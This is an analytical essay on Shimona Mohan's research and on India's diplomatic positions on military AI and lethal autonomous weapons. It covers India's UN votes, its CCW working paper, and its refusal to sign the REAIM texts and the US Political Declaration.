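# Shimona Mohan on India's positions in military AI and autonomous weapons governance

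## Mohan's work and the debates it concerns

Shimona Mohan is a researcher on security, technology and gender who writes about the military uses of artificial intelligence. She works at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva and was previously at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. Some of her work is about India, which is building AI systems for its army, navy and air force while governments debate what rules such systems need. Mohan thinks the Indian programme lacks money and coordination. She also writes about responsible AI, meaning principles and procedures intended to keep AI systems lawful, reliable, explainable and accountable. She finds it curious that India promotes responsible AI in civilian life but did not sign a 2023 international text on responsible AI for the military.

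Mohan has worked at some of the institutions she writes about. According to an early profile, Youth4Disarmament's *Shimona Mohan*, she interned at India's Ministry of External Affairs and at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and held a junior post at UNIDIR around the time she finished a master's degree in Geneva. She was at ORF in 2022 and 2023. Her staff profile, UNIDIR's *Shimona Mohan*, also lists work for the Carnegie Endowment and for the secretariat of Think20, a forum of think tanks, during India's G20 presidency. She was an associate researcher at UNIDIR in August 2025 and a researcher there by October 2026.

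Most of Mohan's general views on military AI go back to *Managing Expectations*, her August 2022 ORF brief on explainable AI. The following April she contributed to Bommakanti, Joshi and colleagues' *Emerging Technologies and India’s Defence Preparedness* (2023), a joint report by ORF and the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore. In their section on satellites, she and Kartik Bommakanti argue that India's forces rely too heavily on ground-based sensors and need a network that links satellites in several orbits to users on the ground. Yogesh Joshi wrote the section on autonomous weapons and Antara Vats the one on AI, so those sections are not evidence of Mohan's views.

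In August 2023 Mohan turned to gender bias in military AI with *Filling the Blanks*, another ORF brief. She continued with the subject at UNIDIR, in a 2024 factsheet written with Cho, *Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, and in a UN News interview by Gaur, *‘Gender bias in AI’ impacts technology use on the battlefield*.

Her main text on India is a 2024 book chapter on "defence AI", her term for every military use of AI, from logistics and translation to weapons. She states in it that the views are her own, not her organisation's. She works mostly from open sources, such as government press releases, news reports and a defence ministry product catalogue. The exception is an off-the-record conversation with an Indian defence policy expert in December 2023, which she cites three times. Two of those citations, which readers cannot check, support criticisms of the Indian programme,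 namely that hardly anyone evaluates the new systems or the training for them and that state laboratories struggle to recruit young scientists.

### Autonomous weapons and the forums that discuss them

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on a definition. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from the New Delhi defence think tank IDSA, defines them as weapons that need "limited to no intervention" from an operator. *Will States Be Able to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Pakistani analysis from CISS, defines them as weapons under "little or no meaningful human control". The difference matters for a missile-defence battery that fires by itself while a crew watches and can switch it off. It could count as autonomous under the first definition but not the second,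 if the crew's control is considered meaningful.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, however they are defined. Under IHL, attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, keep civilian harm proportionate to the expected military advantage, and take precautions to spare civilians. States disagree about whether these duties are enough for weapons that choose their own targets or whether new rules are also needed.

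The main forum for that dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with five protocols through which states restrict particular weapons. Protocol V, for example, requires a party that has fought in a war to mark and clear the explosive remnants on territory it controls (Carnegie Endowment, *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2024). *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bharadwaj and Bhatt, 2024) dates the creation of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS to 2016. The group has met since 2017, and observer states, international organisations and civil society can attend alongside the parties to the convention. The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block an outcome.

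Progress has been slow. In a January 2023 article for the Observer Research Foundation, Mohan called this a catch-22 because the yearly talks have arguably delayed rules, but without the talks there would be no progress at all. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, judged the September 2025 session productive but still found significant differences, including over the definition. The group met again in March 2026 and had until the end of that year to reach a result.

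A second set of discussions, which began outside the UN, covers military AI as a whole. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace* (2025), a UNIDIR report by Persi Paoli, Afina, Mohan and three others, credits both initiatives with moving the debate beyond LAWS but notes that neither is universal. The UN took up the wider subject in December 2024, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, inviting states to give their views on AI in the military domain. A first round of informal exchanges followed in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), published by GCSP, a security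 policy centre in Geneva, raises the possibility of a permanent forum but warns that the great powers are reluctant to make norms together.

These texts differ greatly in legal weight. A new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would be a treaty, legally binding on the states that accepted it. The REAIM texts and the US Political Declaration are political texts, so a government that endorses one makes a public commitment and may be embarrassed if it breaks it, but takes on no new legal duty. A government that refuses to sign breaks no law, and its existing duties under IHL do not change, so its refusal is mainly evidence about its politics.

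### The standard by which she judges states

Mohan's standard starts from the "black box" problem, which is that in many AI systems neither the operator nor the developer can follow why the system produced a particular answer. In the 2022 brief, Mohan gives the example of an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but had learned to recognise the watermarks and copyright tags on the horse pictures in its training data. People tend to find such faults only once the output is wrong, and in a weapon that may be too late. In Mohan's own scenario, an autonomous weapon misclassifies a woman as an object. Even if its designers programmed it never to attack humans, it could attack her while following its rules.

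To show that bias is common, Mohan cites a study of 133 AI systems, of which 44.2 percent showed gender bias and 25.7 percent showed both gender and racial bias. As she makes clear when she returns to the study in 2023, all 133 systems were already known to be biased. The percentages therefore describe the kinds of bias found among biased systems and don't measure how often AI systems in general are biased, let alone military ones.

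Explainable AI is the attempt to open the box. Mohan traces the current interest in it to a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2016, and she sorts the methods into two families. With ante-hoc methods, developers build a model simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish. With post-hoc methods, they leave the black box as it is and use a separate model to explain its outputs afterwards. She reports that the first family scales badly to real tasks, and from this she draws what she considers the central problem of the field, a trade-off between performance and explainability: the more capable the system, the more complex its processing, and the harder it is to explain. She adds that a high-performing system is not necessarily more accurate or less biased than a simple one, only harder to catch out. (She uses "performance" rather loosely here, since accuracy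 is normally a large part of what it means.)

Even a good explanation may not help much. Evaluators of the DARPA projects found that the mental effort of interpreting explanations could make users perform worse. Some experts also say that any one explanation leaves out others. For example, a system that identifies a horse in a picture might highlight the tail when the background mattered just as much. Mohan therefore wants developers to decide in advance who needs to know what, and militaries to train operators to use the explanations.

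All of this was written for the state of the art in 2022, and some of it has dated.

Researchers disputed the trade-off even then, because simple models often do as well as opaque ones on well-structured data, such as tables of records. The trade-off is more plausible for recognising objects in images, which is the task that matters most for weapons. Since 2022 researchers have put considerable effort into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network's internal components compute. They have traced parts of the computation in large language models, but they cannot yet fully explain why a large model produced a given output. Persi Paoli and colleagues still listed the black box as a problem in 2025, and added that it may at times hinder investigations into alleged violations of IHL.

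Her policy demands depend less on the technical details. In the brief Mohan asks for military standards or certification for explainable AI, on the model of two civilian schemes. One is a set of licences from 2019, by researchers from Google, Microsoft and IBM, that test systems for explainability, fairness, accountability, robustness and data quality. The other is a certification scheme from the Responsible AI Institute in which an independent council does the testing and evaluation. She wants the military equivalent to apply whether or not there is political will in a particular case, and she wants independent oversight on top, because companies and contractors who write their own standards have interests of their own. She does not explain who would do the overseeing, or how outsiders would get to see classified systems, and that seems to me

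rit more attention than she gives it. The Indian government has since developed a framework of its own for "trustworthy AI in defence", which, NDTV reports, it presented in Geneva.

Legal review of weapons is the other half of Mohan's standard. Before a military uses a new weapon, its lawyers are supposed to check whether international law prohibits it. In 2022 Mohan observed that several countries did not want to be obliged to review LAWS in a standard way and preferred voluntary or internal reviews on their own terms. In 2023 she objected more sharply that only militaries or allied state research agencies carry out these reviews, nobody outside checks the results, and states have not agreed even to share good practice voluntarily. She holds that every country has a duty to review new weapons, and that parties to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions have a more specific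 duty under Article 36. The specific duty is firmer because it is written in a treaty, but India has not joined that protocol.

In *Military AI and Autonomous Weapons*, an August 2025 Carnegie India podcast with the analyst Charukeshi Bhatt, Mohan set out a wider framework that separates inherent risks from applied ones. Inherent risks lie in the system and its handling, and include design flaws, biased data, vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and operators who trust the machine too much or too little. Applied risks come from how people use the system, such as misuse in targeting, escalation after a miscalculation, or the strengthening of nuclear and cyber threats. The distinction shows a limit of her earlier proposal, because certification can catch a biased dataset, but a system that passes every test can still help to start a war. To address that risk, she looks to confidence-building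 measures between states.

She also argued on the podcast for a "life-cycle approach", meaning legal and ethical oversight from a weapon's design through deployment to decommissioning. A single review before first use makes sense for an artillery shell, which stays the same, but much less for software that developers keep updating. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend a similar approach to governments, with repeated legal reviews, ethics boards and clear rules on who is responsible for what.

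### How much of this is about India

Mohan has written rather little about India's positions in military AI and autonomous weapons governance. The 2022 brief presents India as a newcomer to military AI. It mentions a government plan for 25 defence AI products by 2024 and a 2020 call for papers on explainable AI from the navy's training establishment INS Valsura, whose organisers reasoned that senior officers would not adopt systems they could not trust. *Filling the Blanks*, her longest treatment of weapons reviews and the GGE, does not discuss India. Her 2023 article on Indian AI policy, the Observer Research Foundation's *Emerging technology emerging power*, is almost entirely about civilian AI. In it she criticises an outdated national strategy and fragmented policies, and proposes a "hydra approach", with one national body and policy at the centre and separate guidelines for each sector.

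She extended that proposal to the armed forces in the 2024 chapter, which is mostly about India's domestic programme and its defence technology partnerships. She covers two episodes of India's conduct in international debates, the 2023 REAIM summit and a UN vote later that year. She does not discuss the CCW, IHL or the US Political Declaration there. Omitting the CCW is surprising, because an Indian diplomat chaired the GGE in 2017 and 2018, and Mohan had written about the group's deadlock only a year before the chapter.

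## India's position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations

In her 2024 chapter, Mohan reports that India and Russia were among only five states to vote against a UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2023. She sees this as a sign that the two countries "continue to align politically on defence AI", although India now seeks much of its new military technology elsewhere. Her count is right, but her interpretation is harder to support because India had its own reasons for the vote and moved away from Russia's position within a year.

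### The votes from 2023 to 2025

The vote took place on 1 November 2023 in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), gives the result as 164 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. Belarus, Mali and Niger also voted against, while China, Israel and Türkiye were among those abstaining. In the full Assembly on 22 December the figures were 152, 4 and 11. Niger had switched to abstaining, and both Human Rights Watch (2024) and CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* list the remaining four opponents as Belarus, India, Mali and Russia. (The Carnegie Endowment article gives five for December, which seems to be the committee's figure carried over.)

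Mohan describes the resolution as expressing concern about the possible harm from LAWS. The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to collect views from governments and others and write a report, and it put LAWS on the General Assembly's agenda for the following year. India objected to these procedural steps. According to Bharadwaj and Bhatt, it argued that a process in New York would duplicate the GGE's work in Geneva.

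Russia made the same complaint and went much further. Its delegate opposed any binding instrument or moratorium, and argued that autonomous weapons can do some tasks better than human operators. Many other governments shared the worry about duplication but did not vote no. China gave it as a reason for abstaining. The United States, Australia, Japan and South Korea said that the CCW was the right place for the subject, but voted in favour. Pakistan, which wants a new CCW protocol on these weapons, also voted in favour.

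India's stated reason therefore doesn't explain why it voted against the resolution instead of abstaining, which partly supports Mohan's argument. But the votes on individual paragraphs weaken it. Russia, Belarus and Mali opposed both the paragraph inviting the views of civil society and other outside bodies and the one putting LAWS on the next year's agenda. India abstained on both, as did China, Israel and Türkiye.

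A year later, India abstained on the resolution as a whole, while Russia again voted no, as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) confirms. In its explanation of the vote, India (2024) repeated that parallel mandates waste effort and resources. It also objected to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement", which it thought would extend the discussion beyond LAWS. Support in the full Assembly rose to 166 states, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

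In November 2025 India voted in favour. Mohan's chapter predates this vote, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting alignment with Russia. The vote also does not show that India had changed its mind about a treaty. In explaining it, India (2025) acknowledged that the sponsors had tried to accommodate its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the appropriate forum. The sponsors seem to have shifted their position at least as much as India did.

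### The case India makes

India set out its position most fully in *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a working paper for the GGE in May. India begins with the choice of forum, arguing that the CCW balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns, which matters because governments face different threats. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2024) asked the group to look for common ground that takes account of these "differing security realities". Because the group decides by consensus, India can block any outcome that does not.

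India also has a stake in the GGE's existing work, having chaired the group in 2017 and 2018 while members were developing the eleven guiding principles it adopted in 2019. The principles affirm that IHL applies fully to LAWS, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that states should assess risks and review the legality of new weapons. Although the principles are not binding, Ray found in them and in the group's earlier reports "a powerful norm" that autonomous weapons are not exempt from the limits IHL already sets.

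India then argues that existing law is enough, at least for now. IHL regulates what weapons do, whatever technology they contain, so India wants any rules to cover a weapon's use and effects, not its components. Bharadwaj and Bhatt illustrate the argument with lasers, which armies use for many purposes. CCW Protocol IV prohibits only those designed to blind. The example supports regulating effects, but it is a poor argument against a new treaty, since Protocol IV is itself a treaty. States wrote it because they wanted a specific rule in addition to the general ones, and supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons want the same.

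India is also selective about which existing law it accepts. In 2024 it voted against a paragraph of the LAWS resolution that referred to human rights law and international criminal law, and in 2025 it abstained on a paragraph that referred to human rights law. Both times it said such law was outside the First Committee's subject matter. On a separate 2025 resolution about military AI, which it supported, India (2025) went beyond this procedural objection and rejected any obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. The International Court of Justice has held since 1996 that human rights law continues to apply in wartime. India's claim that existing law is enough is therefore bolder than the same claim from a government that accepts the court's view, because India has less existing law to rely on.

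India's third demand is for a definition. Militaries speak of a human "in the loop" when a person must approve each attack, "on the loop" when the weapon attacks by itself but a person supervises and can stop it, and "out of the loop" when nobody does either. In the working paper, India uses "full autonomy" only for weapons that identify, select and engage targets with the human out of the loop. It wants any framework to exclude weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop, exclude uncrewed vehicles, and cover only weapons designed for use against people.

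This would leave very little to regulate. A missile-defence battery that its crew can switch off would be exempt, which is probably sensible. But a munition that finds and attacks radars on its own would also be exempt because it was not designed to target people, even though it could kill civilians next to the radar. India justifies the restriction by arguing that the main ethical problem is a machine deciding who lives and who dies. That concern is serious, but it is separate from the IHL duties of distinction and proportionality, which protect bystanders whatever the intended target. The exclusion of uncrewed vehicles is even stranger because, taken literally, it covers armed drones that choose their own targets.

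Indian diplomats have cited India's experience with a convention on international terrorism to show why states must first define autonomous weapons. India tabled a draft of that convention at the UN in 1996, and states have still not adopted it because they cannot agree on what terrorism is. The comparison supports India's warning that a treaty will fail if its subject is undefined. But it also shows a risk in India's approach, because states that must agree on a definition before doing anything else may spend decades discussing it.

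India calls a binding instrument premature, a weaker objection than Russia's rejection of one in principle. It backs a two-tier approach that has gained support in the GGE. States would prohibit the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the use of the rest. The prohibition concedes little because, according to Japan's statement in the 2023 UN record, the GGE had already agreed by consensus that nobody may use LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. India's version also does not prohibit developing, producing or selling such weapons, and each government would implement the regulations according to its own policies.

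Instead of a treaty, India has offered to support what Ray called "a politically binding instrument" based on the guiding principles, in effect a formal declaration within the CCW. India would add voluntary safeguards such as fail-safe mechanisms, automatic deactivation, operator training and periodic technical checks. The working paper also mentions certification, but only as a voluntary practice, unlike the independently overseen standards that Mohan proposed.

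Finally, Ray told the GGE that emerging technologies help to reduce poverty, particularly in developing countries, and that governments should avoid stigmatising them. The working paper adds that more precise targeting could reduce civilian deaths. The risk of stigma is a reason to draft a treaty carefully more than a reason to have none. A rule against certain weapons need not restrict crop monitoring or medical software, just as the ban on blinding lasers did not restrict surgical lasers. The claim about civilian deaths is empirical, and India cites no evidence for it in either document. It may be true of some weapons, especially where the alternative is unguided artillery, but precision helps civilians only if the system has picked the right target.

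### Consensus and its critics

Most critics of India's position focus on the forum, where the consensus rule gives the states building the weapons a veto. Bharadwaj and Bhatt report that groups such as Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots accuse some of these states of using the rule to stall a treaty. Egypt made a similar complaint in the First Committee in 2023, blaming the lack of results on states that believe they can keep their dominance in the technology. Meanwhile the weapons are spreading, and the Carnegie Endowment article mentions reports from Ukraine, Libya and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that weapons with some autonomous capabilities may already be in use.

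The usual objection to a treaty made elsewhere is that it would not bind the countries that matter. Meghna Pradhan argues in her IDSA brief that a General Assembly vote could well favour prohibition, but that the resulting treaty would have limited effect because most such treaties do not include the weapon's main users. The treaty against cluster munitions partly supports her view. In 2023 the United States supplied these munitions to Ukraine, and neither country had joined the treaty.

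This reply addresses only half of the criticism. It gives a reason to doubt that a treaty outside the CCW would restrain Russia or the United States, but no reason to think the CCW will produce rules that would restrain them. It is also partly circular when India makes it, because India would be one of the absent military powers and could weaken the argument by joining. Still, the governments that want a treaty have to explain what it would achieve without those powers. A common answer is that it would make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, which is plausible but falls well short of a ban.

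### How Indian analysts explain the position

In the Carnegie Endowment article, Bharadwaj and Bhatt explain India's attachment to the GGE mainly by the group's military and technical expertise, its years of work, and its support from countries such as China, Russia and the United States. They consider a political declaration a useful first step, and cite the UN's 1963 declaration on outer space, which preceded the 1967 treaty. They also mention military need, since autonomous systems could help India watch remote borders and sea lanes. The group's merits explain why India prefers Geneva, but they don't explain India's 2023 vote, because the United States had much the same reasons and voted yes.

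Pradhan's explanation does more to account for the strength of India's opposition. India has two nuclear-armed rivals as neighbours, and she argues that it cannot let a legal framework lock in the advantage of countries with better technology, China above all. She connects this to older refusals. India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty because it saw both as discriminatory, and out of the Ottawa Convention on landmines because of its border with Pakistan. It did join the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, perhaps, she suggests, because their bans are universal and verified. (The biological one has no inspection system, so it fits only half of her explanation.)

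On this account, India would have voted the same way without Russian influence, to keep its options open as it has done with other weapons for decades. The account also suggests that India might support a ban on autonomous weapons that applied equally to all parties, as the chemical weapons treaty does and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not, provided that China joined and someone could check compliance. Neither condition looks close to being met. China has said that it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but in 2018 it described LAWS as weapons that nobody can stop once they are deployed, which few commanders would want anyway.

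The Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, raises verification as one of the difficulties in its November 2025 proposal, *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS*. The underlying AI has so many civilian uses that its development is hard to monitor, and the proposed verification methods are untested. Despite these difficulties, the think tank, which describes India as "on the fence", recommends that the country work towards a binding instrument once states have widely adopted a set of principles for responsible use.

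Takshashila's main disagreement with the government is over the definition of LAWS. It argues that many states define LAWS by complete autonomy because everything below that threshold then counts as acceptable. It wants India to propose rules that cover any weapon able to act autonomously, even one supervised by a human, and that make this supervision a condition of use. Weapons that loiter over an area for long periods would not be allowed to attack autonomously. This is nearly the opposite of India's working paper, which excludes an existing weapon from the framework if a human supervises it. Takshashila's position is stronger, because the systems armies have now are supervised ones, and their operators may approve a machine's choice without really checking it. "On the fence" is a less apt description of India's position, since India has left open when it might accept a treaty but has been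 specific about what the rules should leave out.

### The deadlock and the 2026 Review Conference

In her 2025 podcast conversation with Bhatt, Mohan attributed the GGE's lack of consensus to disputes over definitions, human-machine interaction, and whether regulation should be voluntary or set by treaty. She also described a wider fragmentation, in which military AI touches the separate regimes for nuclear, cyber and conventional weapons but has no framework of its own.

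This is a more useful guide to India's conduct than the remark about Russia in Mohan's chapter. India has taken a clear side in two of the disputes she lists, favouring a narrow definition and, for now, a voluntary instrument. It is more flexible on the role of humans, calling human judgement and oversight essential but allowing them to take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life. India is not alone in this, and Mohan did not single it out. The definitions that other governments have submitted are just as hard to reconcile. France describes LAWS as weapons that can modify their own programming and set their own objectives, while a group of mainly Latin American states includes any weapon that identifies and engages targets without human intervention.

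Mohan also cited UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a legally binding instrument by 2026, but she did not make that demand herself. She said progress would depend on wider participation, national AI strategies and confidence-building between states, all of which governments can pursue without a treaty.

Guterres's deadline will pass without a treaty. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. On the first day, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observer rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted broad support for binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November.

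The result was a compromise. The 128 parties agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument", conference president Julian Thöni told reporters. He said some countries had objected to "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead. The AFP report, The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), does not name those countries, though it describes the United States and Russia as reluctant to be constrained. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" because it sets no clear path to a binding instrument. The instrument could still be a treaty or a political declaration.

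India could have blocked this decision but had little reason to. The work stays in the CCW, and Thöni expects it to establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate, a division much like the two tiers India had endorsed the year before. The question of a treaty, which India considers premature, remains open until about the end of 2028. If the CCW fails again, supporters of a treaty can take the matter to the General Assembly, where India has one vote and no veto. Pradhan described this risk for India in 2025, when she expected the GGE's mandate to run out in 2026.

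## India's refusal to sign the REAIM texts and the US declaration

India explains its UN votes in writing, but it gave no reason for declining to sign the Call to Action at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023. Mohan finds this curious. By her count, about 80 governments attended, including India, and about 60 signed. India also had a record on responsible AI, since NITI Aayog had published a two-part paper in 2021 on principles for civilian AI and how to apply them.

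In her chapter, Mohan offers three possible explanations without choosing between them, and allows that more than one may be true. India may have had conflicting priorities, its diplomatic decision-making may be fragmented, or it may have put its own security ahead of joining a majority coalition, as it did when it stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

India's refusal is a little less puzzling than Mohan suggests. According to Courthouse News, an American legal news service, twenty governments at the summit had not signed by the end, for reasons that were unclear. NITI Aayog's papers are also domestic guidance, which a government can issue while being wary of making promises to other governments. Still, it is hard to see what India was wary of. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* puts the number of signatories at 57 states, including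 the United States, China and every other permanent member of the Security Council except Russia.

### What the signatories accepted

The 25 points of the REAIM (2023) Call to Action contain very little that a government could object to. Signatories say that they will work to keep humans responsible for decisions made with military AI, and that personnel should understand the systems they use. They invite states to write national strategies but do not require it. They even warn that adopting AI too slowly may bring a military disadvantage. The text does not cover autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons or human rights law, and it refers to international law without naming IHL.

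The Seoul text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), better known as the Blueprint for Action, is more specific. Governments that endorse it affirm that military AI must comply with international law, including human rights law "as applicable". They encourage legal reviews and agree that operators should be able to understand and explain a system's outputs. They also stress human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, and take note of the UN's 2023 resolution on LAWS, which India voted against.

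The REAIM (2026) Pathways to Action, from A Coruña, is mostly about putting these principles into practice. It invites states to assess risks before they deploy a system and as conditions change, test systems for defined uses, keep audit trails, and appoint an official such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer. It also encourages them to share their methods for legal review and consider crisis-communication arrangements. The text keeps the reference to human rights law but drops the nuclear clause. Harjani and Liu (2026), in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, find that unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

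All three texts are modest by Mohan's standard. She wants certification with independent oversight, whereas the Pathways recommend certification "where appropriate" and leave each government to arrange it. Signing them would therefore have revealed little about the quality of India's systems, and India's refusal is more useful as evidence about its diplomacy.

### Testing Mohan's explanations

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports that 61 states supported the Blueprint. It does not name them, but India is usually counted among the states that stayed out. Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* lists 45 endorsers, and India, the United States and China are not among them. Earlier counts are lower because governments kept joining. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*,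 counted 35 a week after the summit, and Harjani and Liu counted 40 by 26 February.

India's missing signature on the Call to Action is now unlikely to be an accident. A delegation might fail to sign because it arrived without clearance from its capital, but the text ends with an open invitation to join, so India has had more than three years to correct such a mistake.

Chronic poor coordination is harder to rule out as an explanation. If no ministry is responsible for a subject, India doesn't sign by default. Mohan reports that either the foreign ministry or the defence ministry leads most of India's talks on defence technology, so each could wait for the other to act. India's conduct at the UN counts against this explanation, though. Its diplomats there have submitted a detailed working paper on autonomous weapons and voted paragraph by paragraph on related resolutions, so the government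 could presumably reach a decision on a four-page declaration.

Mohan's explanation of "conflicting priorities" is hard to test because it fits almost any refusal. If she means that India feared slowing its own weapons programme, the texts give little reason for that fear. In the Blueprint, governments state that work on responsible AI does not hamper research and development. If she means that India gives military AI ethics a low priority, that would account for its repeated abstention, but so would the other two explanations.

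Her third explanation holds up best, with some changes. The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is loose, because the REAIM texts are not binding and treat all signatories alike. India also voted with large majorities on both LAWS and military AI in 2025, so it does not avoid majorities in general. It seems to care more about where a majority forms. At the UN, India could support the 2025 military AI resolution while abstaining on two of its paragraphs. In the CCW, where it favours a political declaration, it can block a text outright. A government that dislikes part of a REAIM text has to endorse all of it or decline to endorse it.

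India may also have objected to particular passages, an explanation missing from Mohan's list. At the UN three months earlier, India had rejected human rights obligations in armed conflict. It would therefore have found the Pathways' reference to human rights law awkward to endorse, though perhaps not impossible, since the reference is qualified by the word "applicable". This connection is an inference, because India did not mention REAIM in its UN statement. It also cannot explain India's refusal in 2023, because the Call to Action does not refer to human rights law.

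The nuclear clause may have contributed to India's refusal in Seoul, but India also didn't sign in 2026, when the text no longer had the clause. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the clause was China's main reason for rejecting the Blueprint, and India, like China, has nuclear weapons. Four other nuclear-armed states, the United States, France, Britain and Pakistan, accepted the clause, according to the list of supporters in Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

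Pakistan's signature is awkward for another argument too. It endorsed the Pathways as well, so a disputed border and a nuclear-armed neighbour do not by themselves prevent a government from signing. (Pakistan, as the weaker military power, may expect to gain more from restraint on both sides.)

India's absence in 2026 is weaker evidence of its position than its absence in 2023. In 2023, the United States and China both signed a text that required almost nothing of its signatories, and India's refusal set it apart from a majority coalition. In 2026, both leading AI powers stayed out and most of the 85 states at A Coruña had not signed when the summit closed, so refusing no longer set India apart. Delegates attributed some of the hesitation to tension between the United States and its European allies, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use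 in military* (2026).

### The US Political Declaration

The United States launched its own declaration at the same 2023 summit and issued a revised version that November. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces the revised text, which consists of ten measures and a set of commitments to carry them out. Endorsing governments agree that:

- senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses;
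- each system should have an explicit, well-defined purpose, and developers should test it against that purpose throughout its life;
- operators should know a system's limits well enough not to trust it blindly;
- militaries should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

They also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing the measures.

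Much of the US declaration resembles the voluntary safeguards that India proposed for autonomous weapons in 2025. The declaration refers to IHL and has no clause on human rights law or nuclear weapons, so the objections that might explain India's absence from the later REAIM texts do not apply. Signing would have required India to publish something about its implementation and join a group that Washington had assembled. Either requirement could have deterred India, but it does not appear to have explained this refusal or the first one.

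The declaration also falls short of what Mohan has asked of governments. Under its terms, military AI should be auditable by each state's "relevant defense personnel", with no role for outsiders. In 2023 she criticised weapons reviews for the same lack of outside involvement. She does not mention the declaration in her chapter on India and does not seem to have commented elsewhere on India's absence from it.

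The U.S. State Department (2023) did not name India among the declaration's endorsers in November 2023. In March 2024 Breaking Defense, a defence news site, counted 53 endorsers and described "infamously independent-minded India" as notably absent, despite years of American efforts to build defence ties. The number had reached 54 by the first plenary meeting that month. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that members planned three working groups there. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the figure at close to 60 in October. There is no sign that India joined later.

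Much of Mohan's chapter covers this courtship. She describes iCET, a US-India initiative on critical and emerging technologies, as well as the Quad partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia, and working groups that touch on defence AI. In 2023 India's defence ministry approved the purchase of 31 MQ-9 drones from the American company General Atomics, which planned to assemble them in India. Mohan cautions that many of these partnerships are mainly ministerial conversations and may or may not lead to actual cooperation.

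India accepted American drones and technology talks without accepting American rules for using AI, which suggests that it treats equipment and norms as separate matters. Mohan reports no attempt by Washington to make one depend on the other. This fits her third explanation fairly well but complicates her remark about India's political alignment with Russia. India and Russia both stayed out of the US declaration, but so did China, and India's habit of buying from many countries while committing to little is enough to explain its absence.

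Whether India signs the US declaration has mattered less since 2025. Just Security reports that the declaration's process stopped when the administration changed, and RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a pause in all efforts to advance it. In late 2025 the United States also voted against the UN resolution on military AI, although it had supported an earlier one, and warned of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. India voted for the resolution, which put it closer than the United States to the position the State Department had promoted two years earlier.

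### The New Delhi summit and the civilian track

Mohan describes Indian policy on responsible AI as "two-pronged", with one approach for civilian AI and another for the military. Her description still fits India's diplomacy in February 2026. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that month and helped to produce its joint declaration, but it did not join the declaration that other governments produced at the REAIM summit on military AI, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February.

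India's civilian and military AI policies may not rest on different principles. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the New Delhi declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that leave room for innovation, which it considers close to the Trump administration's position. India also prefers voluntary safeguards on autonomous weapons. In both fields, it wants principles that each government can apply in its own way. Mohan's contrast between a responsible civilian policy and a reluctant military one therefore overstates the difference in substance.

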